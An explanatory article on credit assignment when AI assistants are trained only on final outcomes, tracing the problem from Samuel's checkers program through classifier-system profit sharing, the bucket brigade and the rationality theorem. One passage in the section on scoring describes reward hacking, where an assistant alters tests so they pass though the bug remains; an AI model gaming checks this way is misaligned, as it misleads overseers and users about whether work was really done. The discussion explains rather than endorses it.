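# Rewarding whole action sequences: credit assignment when assistants learn only from outcomes

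## What is the credit assignment problem when only the outcome is scored?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a sequence caused a result that became known only later. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Writers of game-playing programs met the problem early, because a game of checkers or chess takes dozens of moves and ends in a single win, loss or draw. Developers of AI assistants now face it on a larger scale. They train language models to carry out users' requests, often over many steps and with tools such as a file editor, and much of that training gives only one score at the end of a long piece of work.

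Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a program that crashes. The assistant reads the error report, edits the wrong file, undoes the edit, fixes the right file and runs the tests. The tests pass, and the training software records a reward of 1. If they had failed, it would have recorded 0. The credit assignment problem is to work out which of the five steps earned the reward.

Fixing the right file is the obvious step to credit, but the assistant might never have found that file without the error report. The wrong edit did harm, unless seeing the wrong file helped the assistant work out where else to look. The undo mattered only because of the wrong edit, so the tests may fail if the undo alone is removed, but nothing is lost if both steps are. Running the tests changed no code, though the result gave the assistant a reason to stop. The value of each step therefore depends on which other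 steps are present, which makes it hard to divide the score of 1 fairly among the five steps.

Detours of this kind are common. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured how often models backtracked in successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with hidden tests. The rate was 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 9.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, yet they solved 80.2% and 80.8% of the tasks, respectively. A trainer who looked only at the test results would see almost no difference between the two models.

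### The basic terms

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, here everything from the error report to the test result. Where an episode starts and ends determines which steps can share in a reward. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, ended an episode at each external reward, and warned that a chess program with mid-game rewards might then give its early, stage-setting moves no credit for what they made possible later. Coding agents raise the same issue. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a training method from NVIDIA and Tsinghua University, an agent whose patch fails the tests tries again with access to the failed patch and the test feedback. The method scores the two attempts separately, so that a successful second attempt does not reward the patch that failed.

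A *step* is one unit of action in an episode. In the repair, a step is a tool call, such as an edit. Other methods use tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), lines of reasoning, or firings of a rule. The choice of unit matters because equal credit for every token gives a long edit more total credit than a short one.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. For an assistant, the policy is the language model. After the error report, it might open the wrong file with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. Training changes these probabilities. The same weights produce all of them, so a change aimed at one step can also affect other steps.

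The *outcome reward* is the score for the end result of the episode, in this case 1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R_k$$

Here R_k is the reward at step k, and T is the last step. In the repair example, every reward is 0 except the last, which is 1. With γ = 1, the return is 1 from each of the five steps. With γ = 0.9, it is 1 for running the tests, 0.9 for the fix and about 0.66 for reading the report. Discounting is itself a crude way to assign credit, because it gives more credit to later steps regardless of what they did.

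*Expected value* is the average return over many attempts that continue from the same point under the same policy. An average is necessary because the same model can pass a task on one try and fail it on another. The software agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solved 39.0% of its test problems with one attempt and 58.4% with ten.

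*Advantage* is how much better an action did than was to be expected. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected value in situation s and Q(s, a) is the expected value once the assistant has taken action a there. A *critic* is a learned model that predicts the final reward from a partly finished episode. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all attempts at this repair succeed and that an accurate critic made these forecasts:

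| Step | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the error report | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Edits the wrong file | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Undoes the edit | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Fixes the right file | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The changes add up to 0.50, the difference between the reward of 1 and the reward expected at the start. *Episodic credit*, which gives every step of an episode the same credit, would apply +0.50 to all five steps, including the wrong edit. Even the critic's column reflects luck as well as the assistant's choices. Running the tests did not improve the code, and the last 0.05 is only the remaining uncertainty being resolved in the assistant's favour. If the policy always runs the tests at that point, the advantage of running them, as the formula defines it, is zero.

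### Origins in game playing

In July 1959, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for the IBM 704 that scored board positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights as it played. After each move, the program compared its saved score for an earlier position with a score obtained by looking several moves ahead from the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position should have scored higher.

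To keep small fluctuations from disturbing the weights, Samuel made the program ignore any delta below a minimum. As a result, credit went to positions that permitted "spectacular moves" instead of the earlier positions that had made the groundwork possible. He wrote that nobody had yet devised a precise way to assign credit correctly. As a workaround, he had the program lengthen the stretch of moves under comparison until delta passed the minimum, then correct the weights for the position at the start of the stretch. This kept credit from falling too late in the chain of moves, but Samuel conceded that it could now fall too early.

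Samuel's program also learned from whole games. One player, Alpha, kept changing its weights during each game, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's entire scoring system. A chance win could pass bad weights to Beta, so Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games first.

Two years later, Marvin Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it, and Pignatelli and colleagues still start from this general form of the problem. If winning a chess game takes a million decisions, he asked, could each receive a millionth of the credit? He thought this would work only if the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, and he judged the machines that met this condition to be correspondingly weak at solving problems.

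Minsky's example of a failure is a system by Friedberg that generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them and, after each success, made each instruction more likely to appear again in the same place. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way the system assigned credit, because a program works when groups of its instructions function together. The wrong edit and its undo depend on each other in the same way, on a smaller scale.

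### Scoring, causation and learning

Discussions of outcome training often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Better credit assignment does not help when the outcome itself is scored wrongly. In the repair, the tests may pass although the bug remains, because no test covers it or because the assistant altered the tests. Altering the tests is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. A perfect method of assigning credit would identify exactly the steps that wrongly made the tests pass, and training would then reinforce them.

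Identifying which steps caused an outcome requires a comparison. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines a step's contribution as the difference in expected reward between the action taken and a stated alternative, starting from the same state and with the rest of the procedure held fixed. The choice of alternative can reverse the assessment. Editing the wrong file looks harmful compared with fixing the right one immediately, but excellent compared with deleting the source code. The assessment also depends on what the assistant could have known. If the error report pointed to the wrong file, editing it was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from gaps in information and from deliberate exploration, and finds that most current methods do not.

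Knowing what caused the outcome does not settle how the policy should change. The undo helped, and a developer wants an assistant that recovers from its mistakes, but not one that makes more mistakes to recover from. A step can also be essential and leave nothing to learn. If the assistant already reads the error report every time, training cannot make it do so more often. Pignatelli and colleagues therefore separate policy evaluation, which estimates how good a policy's situations and actions are, from policy improvement, which uses those estimates to change the policy.

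### What each kind of feedback leaves unobserved

Test results are a common reward for coding agents. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward of 1 or 0 from the tests, with a penalty when a run exceeds a set number of turns. The penalty lowers the score of the whole run without identifying which turns were wasted. A pass doesn't show which route the assistant took, or how the code behaves in ways the tests don't exercise. A failure can be even less informative, because a minor error can invalidate an entire run in long software tasks, as *SPROUT* (2026) points out. An assistant can read the error report sensibly, find the right file, and still score 0 because of one typo.

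When models are trained on mathematics, software usually compares the final answer with a known solution but does not check the reasoning. The answer may be right only because two mistakes cancelled out or the model guessed correctly.

A user's rating can reflect qualities that no test measures, such as clarity or tact. But a user who rates a repaired program has often seen only the assistant's final message, may be unable to judge the code, and may discover a fault weeks later. The rating also depends on how strict the user is.

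When a person picks the better of two responses, it matters less how strict that person is. According to Zhang, InstructGPT, an early assistant whose answers ran to about 500 tokens, relied on this kind of feedback. The choice only ranks the two responses. It doesn't show whether either is good, how much better one is than the other, or which passage decided the choice.

### How long the episodes are

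The five-step repair is a miniature. Zhang gives the following typical ranges, where a turn is one response from the model together with whatever the environment sends back:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
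| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Counts from actual runs fall within or somewhat above the range for software. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found an average of about 31 tool calls per task for GPT-5 and about 50 for two Qwen3-Coder models. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median run took 39 to 42 turns with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 with a 550-billion-parameter model. Run length also depends on the surrounding software. *TurnCost* (2026) sampled 600 published runs, and the typical length for one Qwen model was 97 turns with one set of tools and 134 with another.

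*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a finding that agent tasks use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning or chat task, and that usage on the same task can vary up to 30-fold between runs. These totals overstate the number of decisions that need credit, because most of the tokens are input (files, test logs and the earlier conversation) and only what the assistant writes counts as its action.

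A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, so a run of 70 turns yields at most one bit of feedback on all of them. Zhang judges that giving every step the same credit works reasonably well within a single reasoning answer but becomes less informative over long agent tasks. Zhang also acknowledges that no universal law relates the noise in training to length alone.

Three kinds of method use such a score to change behaviour. Profit sharing, which Grefenstette analysed in classifier systems (learning programs made of competing if-then rules), gives every rule that was active in an episode a share of the reward at the end. Reward modelling trains a separate model on human judgements and uses its scores as the reward. Reinforcement fine-tuning samples outputs from a language model, grades them and makes the better-graded ones more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization)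 does this by comparing each episode's reward with the average for several attempts at the same task.

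## How did profit sharing reward a whole chain of rules?

The computer scientist John Holland proposed classifier systems in 1976. Each if-then rule, or "classifier", has a strength, a number that represents how useful the rule has been. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes two learning processes that run side by side in these programs. The first adjusts the strengths as rewards arrive. The second is a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, which recombines strong rules into new ones and deletes others to make room. A rule that receives too much credit therefore fires too often and also passes its parts on to new rules.

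### From matching to reward

Grefenstette reduced the design to a model simple enough to analyse. In this model a step is the firing of one rule, and an episode runs as follows:

1. The system compares the current state with the condition of every rule. A condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111.
2. Every matching rule makes a bid equal to b × strength, where b is a constant between 0 and 1.
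3. One rule wins, with a probability equal to its share of the total bids.
4. The winning rule fires, and its action produces the next state.
5. The cycle repeats until the system reaches a state that carries an external reward, which ends the episode.

If two rules match, one with strength 300 and one with strength 100, the first fires three times out of four. The strengths thus define a policy, which the system changes only by revising its estimates of the rules' worth. (Policy gradients, the method behind reinforcement fine-tuning, adjust the probabilities directly.) Even when every estimate is right, bidding in proportion to strength sometimes selects the worse rule. If one matching rule leads to a reward of 200 and the other to 300, the first still fires 40% of the time.

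### CS-1

Holland and Judith Reitman built the first working classifier system, Cognitive System Level 1 (CS-1), in 1978. By Bull's account, it selected the ten best-qualified matching rules on each cycle and chose among them at random, with unequal odds. It also kept an ordered record of every rule that had supplied an action since the last reward. When a reward came, CS-1 adjusted the payoff that each recorded rule predicted. It maintained or raised predictions that were no higher than the actual reward and greatly reduced those that were too high.

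Grefenstette points out that rules that fired early in the record usually received less reward than those that fired near the end. CS-1 compared each rule's prediction with that of the next rule to fire, and increased the reduction in reward whenever the later prediction was higher. It had no fixed schedule for the reduction, but predictions tend to rise as a reward gets closer, so in practice the reduction grew with the delay between an action and its reward. Later work on profit sharing produced the rationality theorem, a condition on how steeply such shares must fall towards the start of an episode.

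Holland and Reitman tested CS-1 on a maze with seven locations, two actions and two types of reward. The program started in the middle and, depending on an internal value, had to keep going left or keep going right until it reached the end. Two general rules were enough, one for each direction. This made credit assignment easy, because the best run fired the same rule repeatedly, so rewarding the whole chain meant rewarding that one rule. CS-1 then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained copy did.

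### The profit-sharing plan

A decade later Grefenstette dropped the smaller payments for early rules and called the result the profit-sharing plan. When an episode ends, each rule that fired during it pays its bid and collects a fraction b of the external reward. For a rule i with strength S_i and an episode t that ends in reward p(t), the update is:

$$S_i(t+1) = S_i(t) - b\,S_i(t) + b\,p(t) = (1-b)\,S_i(t) + b\,p(t)$$

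In his example, the rule's strength is 100, b is 0.1 and the reward is 500. The rule loses a tenth of its strength (10) and gains a tenth of the reward (50), which brings its strength to 140. The gap between strength and reward therefore shrinks from 400 to 360. It shrinks by a tenth each time the rule takes part in an episode with the same reward, so after seven such episodes the strength is about 309.

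Applying the update repeatedly shows what the number measures. After n episodes in which the rule fired, with rewards p_1 to p_n, its strength is:

$$S_n = (1-b)^n S_0 + b\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-b)^{n-k}\,p_k$$

The starting value S_0 fades away, leaving an average of final rewards that gives recent episodes more weight. With b = 0.1, the latest reward has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the last 22 rewards together make up about 90% of the total. A rule's strength under profit sharing is therefore a forecast of the final reward in an episode where the rule fires.

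Every active rule receives the same payment, but their strengths change by different amounts. The update is equivalent to adding b × (p − S_i) to each rule's strength, so an episode that pays 500 adds 40 to a rule with strength 100 and takes 10 from a rule with strength 600. Each rule's payment is therefore compared with its own record. A harmful rule will still sometimes gain from a lucky episode. Its strength ends up low only if, over many episodes, the ones in which it fires go worse than the others.

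### The bucket brigade

By the time Grefenstette published his analysis, most classifier systems had stopped paying rules at the end of the episode. Holland had replaced the scheme in CS-1 with the bucket brigade, which takes its name from the line of people who pass buckets of water along to a fire. In Grefenstette's simplified version, if rule i fires and rule j fires on the next step, then:

$$S_i \leftarrow (1-b)\,S_i + b\,S_j$$

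This update is the same as profit sharing's, except that it uses the next rule's strength instead of the final reward. Only the last rule in the chain receives the reward directly. Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* compares each rule to a middleman, who buys from suppliers and must sell to consumers for at least as much. A rule survives if, on average, it receives at least as much strength from the rules that follow it as it passes back to the rules before it.

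At equilibrium, when strengths have stopped changing, all the rules in a chain have the same strength. The proof takes three lines:

1. If the strength of rule i no longer changes, then S_i = (1 − b)S_i + bS_{i+1}.
2. Subtracting (1 − b)S_i from both sides leaves bS_i = bS_{i+1}, so S_i = S_{i+1}.
3. The same holds for each neighbouring pair, so S_1 = S_2 = … = S_n, and with a constant reward p* the last rule settles at p*.

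On a single chain with a constant reward, then, the two schemes arrive at the same numbers. They differ in how long they take. Suppose three rules always fire in the same order, each starts at 100, b is 0.1 and every episode pays 500:

| After episode | Profit sharing, all three rules | Bucket brigade, first rule | Bucket brigade, second rule | Bucket brigade, last rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
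| 2 | 176 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 208.4 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

The first rule gains nothing until the third episode, and then only 0.4. Holland acknowledged that a sequence must be repeated about n times before a reward reaches a rule n steps before the end. His remedy was a "bridging" rule that stays active throughout a plan. His example was a general "going home" rule, which collects the payoff on arrival. The next time the journey begins, it passes part of the gain directly to the rule that started the journey.

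Despite this delay, the bucket brigade has the advantage of needing almost no memory. A rule gives up strength on one step and receives strength on the next, so the system never has to store the whole sequence. The scheme also weakens free riders. Holland describes a rule that sends the message a valuable rule needs, but doesn't bring about the situation in which the valuable rule can act. The free rider loses its bid every time it fires, but often the valuable rule cannot follow, so the free rider receives nothing in return. Its strength falls until it can no longer compete.

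### One rule in two places

The schemes behave differently when the same rule belongs to two chains with different endings. Grefenstette built a small example with ten states, and suggested reading it as the end of a game of Othello. Half the episodes start in state A, where there is only one route: rules R1, R3 and R6 fire in turn, and the episode ends in a big win worth 1000. The other half start in state B. After R2 fires, the system can fire either R5 and then R7, for a narrow win worth 300, or R4 and then R6, for a loss worth 0. R6 is therefore in both chains, and the move it recommends wins in state E but loses in state F.

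Grefenstette switched the genetic algorithm off, gave all rules a strength of 100, set b to 0.1 and ran 1,000 episodes under each scheme. The final strengths were:

| Rule | Where it leads | Profit sharing | Bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | First step to the big win | 1000 | 648 |
| R3 | Second step to the big win | 1000 | 645 |
| R2 | First step from B | 299 | 567 |
| R4 | Towards the loss | 4 | 644 |
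| R5 | Towards the narrow win | 300 | 300 |
| R6 | Big win from E, loss from F | 999 | 531 |
| R7 | Last step to the narrow win | 300 | 300 |

Under the bucket brigade, R4 ends up more than twice as strong as R5, although R4 always leads to a loss. At the final strengths, R4 would win about 68% of its contests with R5. R4 gets its strength from R6, which is strong because it keeps winning in state E in episodes where R4 never fires. Each loss weakens R6, but the next episode that starts from A strengthens it again.

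Profit sharing bypasses R6 and updates R4 directly from the final reward, which was 0 every time. R4 lost a tenth of its strength each time it fired, so its strength fell from 100 to about 4 after 30 or 31 firings. From then on the system almost always chose R5. R6 hardly ever fired in state F any more, and its strength climbed to 999.

The average reward per episode was 628 under profit sharing and 526 under the bucket brigade. The maximum possible average was 650, the midpoint between 1000 and 300. Choosing between R4 and R5 by coin toss would average 575, so the strengths the bucket brigade learned led to worse results than having no preference.

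The difficulty arises because R6 has a single value for two situations, E and F. If each had its own rule, the bucket brigade would value those rules at 1000 and 0, R4's value would fall towards 0, and the schemes would agree about which route to take from B. In reinforcement learning terms, Hayashi and Suematsu explain that once rules contain "don't care" symbols such as #, even a fully visible environment behaves as if the learner could see only part of it. General rules let a classifier system cover many situations with few rules, so Grefenstette expected cases like R6 to be common in any large problem.

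Profit sharing also has a weakness, because its rule strengths don't indicate which rules work together. R2 and R5 happen to end up with similar strengths, but Grefenstette notes that if the loss paid 300 instead of 0, R6 would settle between 300 and 1000, while R1 and R3, which always fire before it on the winning route, would stay at 1000. Under the bucket brigade, rules that often fire in sequence drift towards a common strength, as the proof predicts, and Grefenstette made use of this.

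### Eight decisions before a reward

His larger experiment had 288 states in 9 rows and 32 columns. An episode started in the top row and took eight steps to reach the bottom, moving left, straight ahead or right at each step. Final rewards ranged from 0 to 1000 and averaged 250, with two peaks separated by low rewards. Early steps mattered a great deal. For example, from the first starting state, at least seven of the eight moves had to go right to reach the nearest top reward. The rule format allowed 19,683 different rules, and a classifier system could hold at most 128 at once, so the genetic algorithm had to find good rules while the credit scheme was still estimating their value.

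After training, Grefenstette tested the resulting rules on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results of five runs:

| System | What received credit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Nothing | 250 |
| Bucket brigade | Single rules | 468 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules | 632 |
| LS-1.0 | Whole lists of rules | 724 |
| LS-1.5 | Whole lists, plus profit sharing for single rules | 791 |
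| RUDI | Whole lists, plus both schemes for single rules | 943 |
| Best possible | – | 1000 |

The last three systems descend from LS-1, a program by Stephen Smith that kept a population of complete rule lists. It scored each list by its overall performance, copied the better lists more often, and made new ones by joining part of one list to part of another. Neighboring rules tended to stay together in the new lists, but LS-1 had no good way to place cooperating rules side by side.

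RUDI, Grefenstette's own system, keeps two strengths for every rule, one from profit sharing and one from the bucket brigade. When several rules match, the profit-sharing strength determines the odds of each one firing. Before RUDI recombines two lists of rules, it sorts each by bucket-brigade strength. This brings rules from the same chain together, so new lists are more likely to inherit them together. Adding profit sharing to LS-1.0 raised the average by 67 points, and adding the sorting raised it by another 152.

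LS-1.0 selected whole lists of rules by their total performance. It chose at random among matching rules and kept no record of any rule's value, yet it did better than both pure classifier systems, which credited single rules in different ways. The comparison was uneven, because the LS-1 systems worked with 50 lists of 64 rules each, while a classifier system had one set of 128. RUDI's lead over LS-1.0 and LS-1.5 is stronger evidence for combining levels of credit, because all three shared the same design and number of trials.

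Grefenstette did not consider the comparison between profit sharing and the bucket brigade settled. The results depended on parameters such as b, the population size and how often the genetic algorithm ran, which nobody yet had much experience tuning. He reported similar results on six other state spaces of his own design and called for more systematic tests. The bucket brigade's low score agreed with earlier work by Rick Riolo, in which classifier systems had trouble with chains of about this length unless they had specially designed bridging rules. Weiß (1994), in *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems*, took it as established that profit sharing typically performs clearly better, though it needs more memory and has a higher peak of computation.

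### One chain at a time

Profit sharing also requires that the episode not end too early, as it would in the chess program with mid-game rewards, and it assumes that a single chain of rules is active. In many classifier systems, several rules fire at once. Profit sharing would reward all of them, including those that had nothing to do with the result, and Grefenstette doubted that it would work well there.

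Gilbert, Bell and Valenzuela (1995), in *Adaptive Learning of Process Control and Profit Optimization Using a Classifier System*, studied a problem that met both conditions. They simulated a batch chemical reaction in which one ingredient must be heated to combine with itself before a second ingredient turns the result into the product. Adding the second ingredient too early produces waste. Every five minutes of simulated time, a rule determined the settings of the heating, cooling and inlet valves. The reward came from the return on capital for the finished batch. The heating steps earn nothing by themselves, and the whole batch is one long chain with a natural end. They chose profit sharing for that reason, and because the bucket brigade has difficulty with long chains.

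Gilbert and colleagues changed Grefenstette's plan in two ways. In his plan, each rule receives its fraction of the full reward no matter how many others fired, so rules on a long route to a given reward receive as much as rules on a short one. Gilbert and colleagues instead divided the reward among the rules, which favours shorter chains. For example, a reward of 20 gives each firing 2 if there were ten firings and 1 if there were twenty. They also gave the last rule no reward when the simulator stopped a batch, which it did as soon as the projected profit fell. They already knew that this rule's step had caused the fall, so they didn't need to rely on averages to identify it.

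### Averaging outcomes and passing predictions back

Reinforcement learning has general names for the two approaches. A Monte Carlo method waits until the end of an episode and moves its estimate towards the return that followed. A temporal-difference method moves its estimate towards the next reward plus its own estimate for the situation that comes next. For the value V of a situation s, with learning rate α, return Z, next reward r, discount factor γ and next situation s′, the updates are:

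$$\text{Monte Carlo:}\quad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,Z - V(s)\,]$$

$$\text{Temporal difference:}\quad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The first line is profit sharing and the second is the bucket brigade, with b as the learning rate, no discounting and no reward before the end. The main difference is that classifier systems attach the values to rules rather than situations. Drugowitsch and Barry (2005), in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, likewise compare end-of-episode updates of all active rules to Monte Carlo methods. *ZCS Redux* places the bucket brigade closest to Sarsa, a temporal-difference method that uses the value of the action taken next. The better-known Q-learning uses the value of the best available action instead. The idea of comparing successive predictions goes back to Samuel's checkers program, which influenced Holland.

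The Monte Carlo target is a real outcome, so it doesn't carry over errors from other estimates, but it includes the effects of everything that happened after the step. R2 in the ten-state example is the only rule that can fire in state B, yet its episodes ended in 0 or 300 depending on a later choice. Its strength therefore reflected that choice as well as R2 itself, and approached 300 only as the choice improved. A temporal-difference target varies less because the next estimate already averages over many endings. The next rule's strength acts as a critic, and if it is wrong, the error passes to earlier rules. This happened with R6, whose strength doesn't distinguish winning positions from losing ones, and the error passed to R4 and then to R2.

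### Why classifier research moved on

The first change, from CS-1 to the bucket brigade, came before anyone had compared the two kinds of credit directly. Bull connects it to a weakness of CS-1's genetic algorithm, which tended to converge on one rule and could keep two only by breeding the rules for each action separately. Holland also wanted many rules to act in parallel, which suits passing credit locally from rule to rule. The redesign dropped CS-1's penalty for rules that predicted more reward than they obtained, and instead rewarded rules for what they obtained on average. Bull considers this perhaps the most significant difference between the two systems.

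Holland's full design was complicated and hard to get working, and interest declined. Several researchers tried to fix how the bucket brigade handled long chains. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (Stewart Wilson, 1987) proposed a hierarchy of modules that would keep each chain short. In Grefenstette's illustration, entering a restaurant, getting a table and eating form one chain, while finding and opening the door form a separate, lower-level chain. *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* (Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues, 1989) combined the bucket brigade with grouped rules and backwards averaging, and got better results on simple mazes in experiments it described as limited.

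Wilson's later systems used more ideas from reinforcement learning. He had noticed that nothing in one of his earlier programs favoured the quickest route to a reward, which the equal-strength proof would lead one to expect. ZCS, which he presented in 1994, multiplies the credit each rule passes back to the one before it by a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.71 and a final reward of 1000, the first rule of a three-step route settles at a strength of about 504 and the first rule of a ten-step route at about 46, so the system usually chooses the shorter route.

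XCS followed in 1995 and returned to the older concern with accuracy. Its genetic algorithm favours rules that predict their reward correctly, whether the reward is large or small. A rule such as R6, which brings 1000 in one state and 0 in another, predicts badly and rarely reproduces. Two narrower rules, one for each state, predict well and replace it. This addresses the cause of the fault in the ten-state example and lets the system keep passing predictions back one step at a time.

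According to Drugowitsch and Barry, XCS still had difficulty finding the best solutions when many actions came before the reward. They tried eligibility traces, a compromise between the one-step and Monte Carlo methods that updates every recent step at once and gives older steps less weight. They tested this in a world where the shortest route took seven steps and only the last one earned a reward. They had expected faster learning, but in some cases the traces made XCS perform worse. The genetic algorithm kept producing new rules, some of them too general, and the traces carried the wrong predictions back along the chain.

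## When does profit sharing reward useless steps and idle agents?

Suppose a program can take two actions in a state. Action a reaches the goal, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, and action b leads back to the same state. The program chooses b three times before it chooses a. If profit sharing credits each choice with the full reward, b gets a total of 3 and a gets 1, even though b only delayed the goal.

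This lead comes from adding up the credit. Grefenstette's profit-sharing plan instead moves each rule's strength towards the final reward. Every episode ends with a reward of 1, so both strengths approach 1, and a program that chooses in proportion to strength keeps picking b half the time. Later researchers, many of them in Japan, added each rule's share of the reward to its strength, so they needed a schedule of shares that would prevent loops from gaining more strength.

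### The rationality theorem

In 1994, Miyazaki, Yamamura and Kobayashi published a condition for such schedules, now known as the rationality theorem. A detour is a stretch of an episode that starts and ends in the same state. A rule is useless if it has fired only on detours in every episode so far. In the example, b is useless and a is useful. If a schedule meets the condition, a useless rule can never become the most strongly rewarded rule in its state.

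Count the steps back from the reward, so that f_0 is the share of the last step, f_1 the share of the step before it, and f_{W−1} the share of the first step in an episode of W steps. The condition is:

$$L\sum_{j=i}^{W-1} f_j < f_{i-1}\qquad\text{for every } i = 1,\dots,W-1$$

Here L is the largest number of useful rules that compete in any one state, so each share must be more than L times the sum of the shares for all earlier steps. Matsui and Ohwada (2008), in *Rationality of Profit Sharing Based on Expected Value*, give the same condition with the steps counted forwards. Ichimura and Igaue (2013), in *Hierarchical Modular Reinforcement Learning Method and Knowledge Acquisition of State-Action Rule*, count backwards, but their printed sum starts at j = 1 instead of j = i. This is a misprint, because no positive shares could meet the condition as printed.

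L comes from the hardest case for profit sharing, where L different actions in one state lead straight to the goal and one useless action leads back to the same state. After n episodes, at least one of the L actions has ended n/L or more of them, so it has received at least (n/L)f_0 in credit. The useless action has received at most n(f_1 + f_2 + …), which happens if it filled every other step of all n episodes. It receives less credit than the best of the L actions if L(f_1 + f_2 + …) < f_0, which is the condition for i = 1. The other values of i cover loops further from the goal, where the action that leaves the loop receives only f_{i−1}.

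Shares that shrink by a constant factor M with each step back satisfy the theorem if M is at least L + 1. The shares of all the steps before a given step then add up to less than 1/(M − 1) of that step's share, so L times their sum is less than that share. In the loop, L is 1, so M = 2 is enough. Action a receives 1, and the three firings of b receive 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. However often b fires, its total credit for the episode stays below 1.

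Papers sometimes misstate this factor. Matsui and Ohwada allow each share to be 1/L of the next one. When L = 1, this makes the shares equal, which is what gave b its threefold lead. *The consideration of rationality of Profit Sharing with roulette action selection* (Kawai, Ueno and Tatsumi, 2005) also uses 1/L, but its L counts every available action, including the useless one, so its version agrees with L + 1.

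The guarantee is modest. A project summary in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, describes two aims: the learner should not reinforce useless rules, and it should keep earning some reward, though not necessarily the best. Adding up strengths also favors whichever route is rewarded first, and Kodama, Miyazaki and Kobayashi (2018), in *Proposal and Evaluation of Reward Sharing Method Based on Safety Level*, report that the early phase of learning strongly influences the final result.

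### The cost of steep shares

The theorem keeps loops in check by concentrating credit near the end of the episode. With a reward of 1, the shares shrink as follows:

| Useful rules per state (L) | Smallest factor (M) | Share 5 steps back | Share 10 steps back | Share 20 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1 millionth |
| 2 | 3 | 0.004 | 17 millionths | 3 ten-billionths |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0003 | 1 ten-millionth | 1 hundred-trillionth |

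A rule 20 steps from the reward barely changes from its starting strength, so the program keeps choosing at random at that step. *Coherence Collapse* counted about 31 tool calls per GPT-5 task. With M = 3, the first of those calls would receive about 5 quadrillionths of the reward.

An experiment from 2000 measured the extra learning time. Arai, Sycara and Payne, in *Experience-based Reinforcement Learning to Acquire Effective Behavior in a Multi-agent Domain*, simulated two vehicles that carried evacuees across a grid of 5 by 3 squares. The vehicles learned separately, could not communicate, and had to find one of two shelters whose positions changed between episodes. One version of profit sharing followed the theorem, with each step's share 0.3 times the next step's. The other used much flatter shares and removed loops from the record before distributing the reward. Whenever a vehicle returned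 to a state it had already visited, the program deleted the steps in between, so they received no reward.

After 1,000 episodes, the vehicles needed an average of 26.70 steps with the steep shares and 14.21 with the loops cut out. After 100,000 episodes, the averages were 6.80 and 6.78, while Q-learning still averaged 8.98. In this small world, steep shares slowed learning but hardly changed the final average.

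Cutting out loops depends on recognizing when a state has recurred. A driver told to turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second could mistake the second light for the first. The loop-cutting program would then delete the necessary left turn. In the repair of the crashing program, the assistant made a wrong edit and then undid it. A developer could treat those steps as a loop only by ignoring everything the assistant had read in between.

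### Weaker conditions

Other researchers kept the loops in the record and asked whether the theorem demands too much. It covers the worst possible run of episodes, and such runs are rare. Matsui and Ohwada analysed the average case instead. Let p be the probability of choosing the useless action in the one-state loop, and let γ be the ratio of each share to the next one (1/M in the notation above). With a reward of 1, their formulas give:

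$$\text{useless action: } \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma p}\qquad\qquad \text{all exits together: } 1$$

A useless action that holds a fraction p of the total strength therefore receives a fraction γp of the average new credit. If p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it receives 45% of the new credit, so its share of the strength gradually shrinks. With γ = 0.5, it receives only 25%, and its share shrinks faster. With equal shares of credit (γ = 1), it receives 50%, the same as its current share, so its share doesn't shrink on average.

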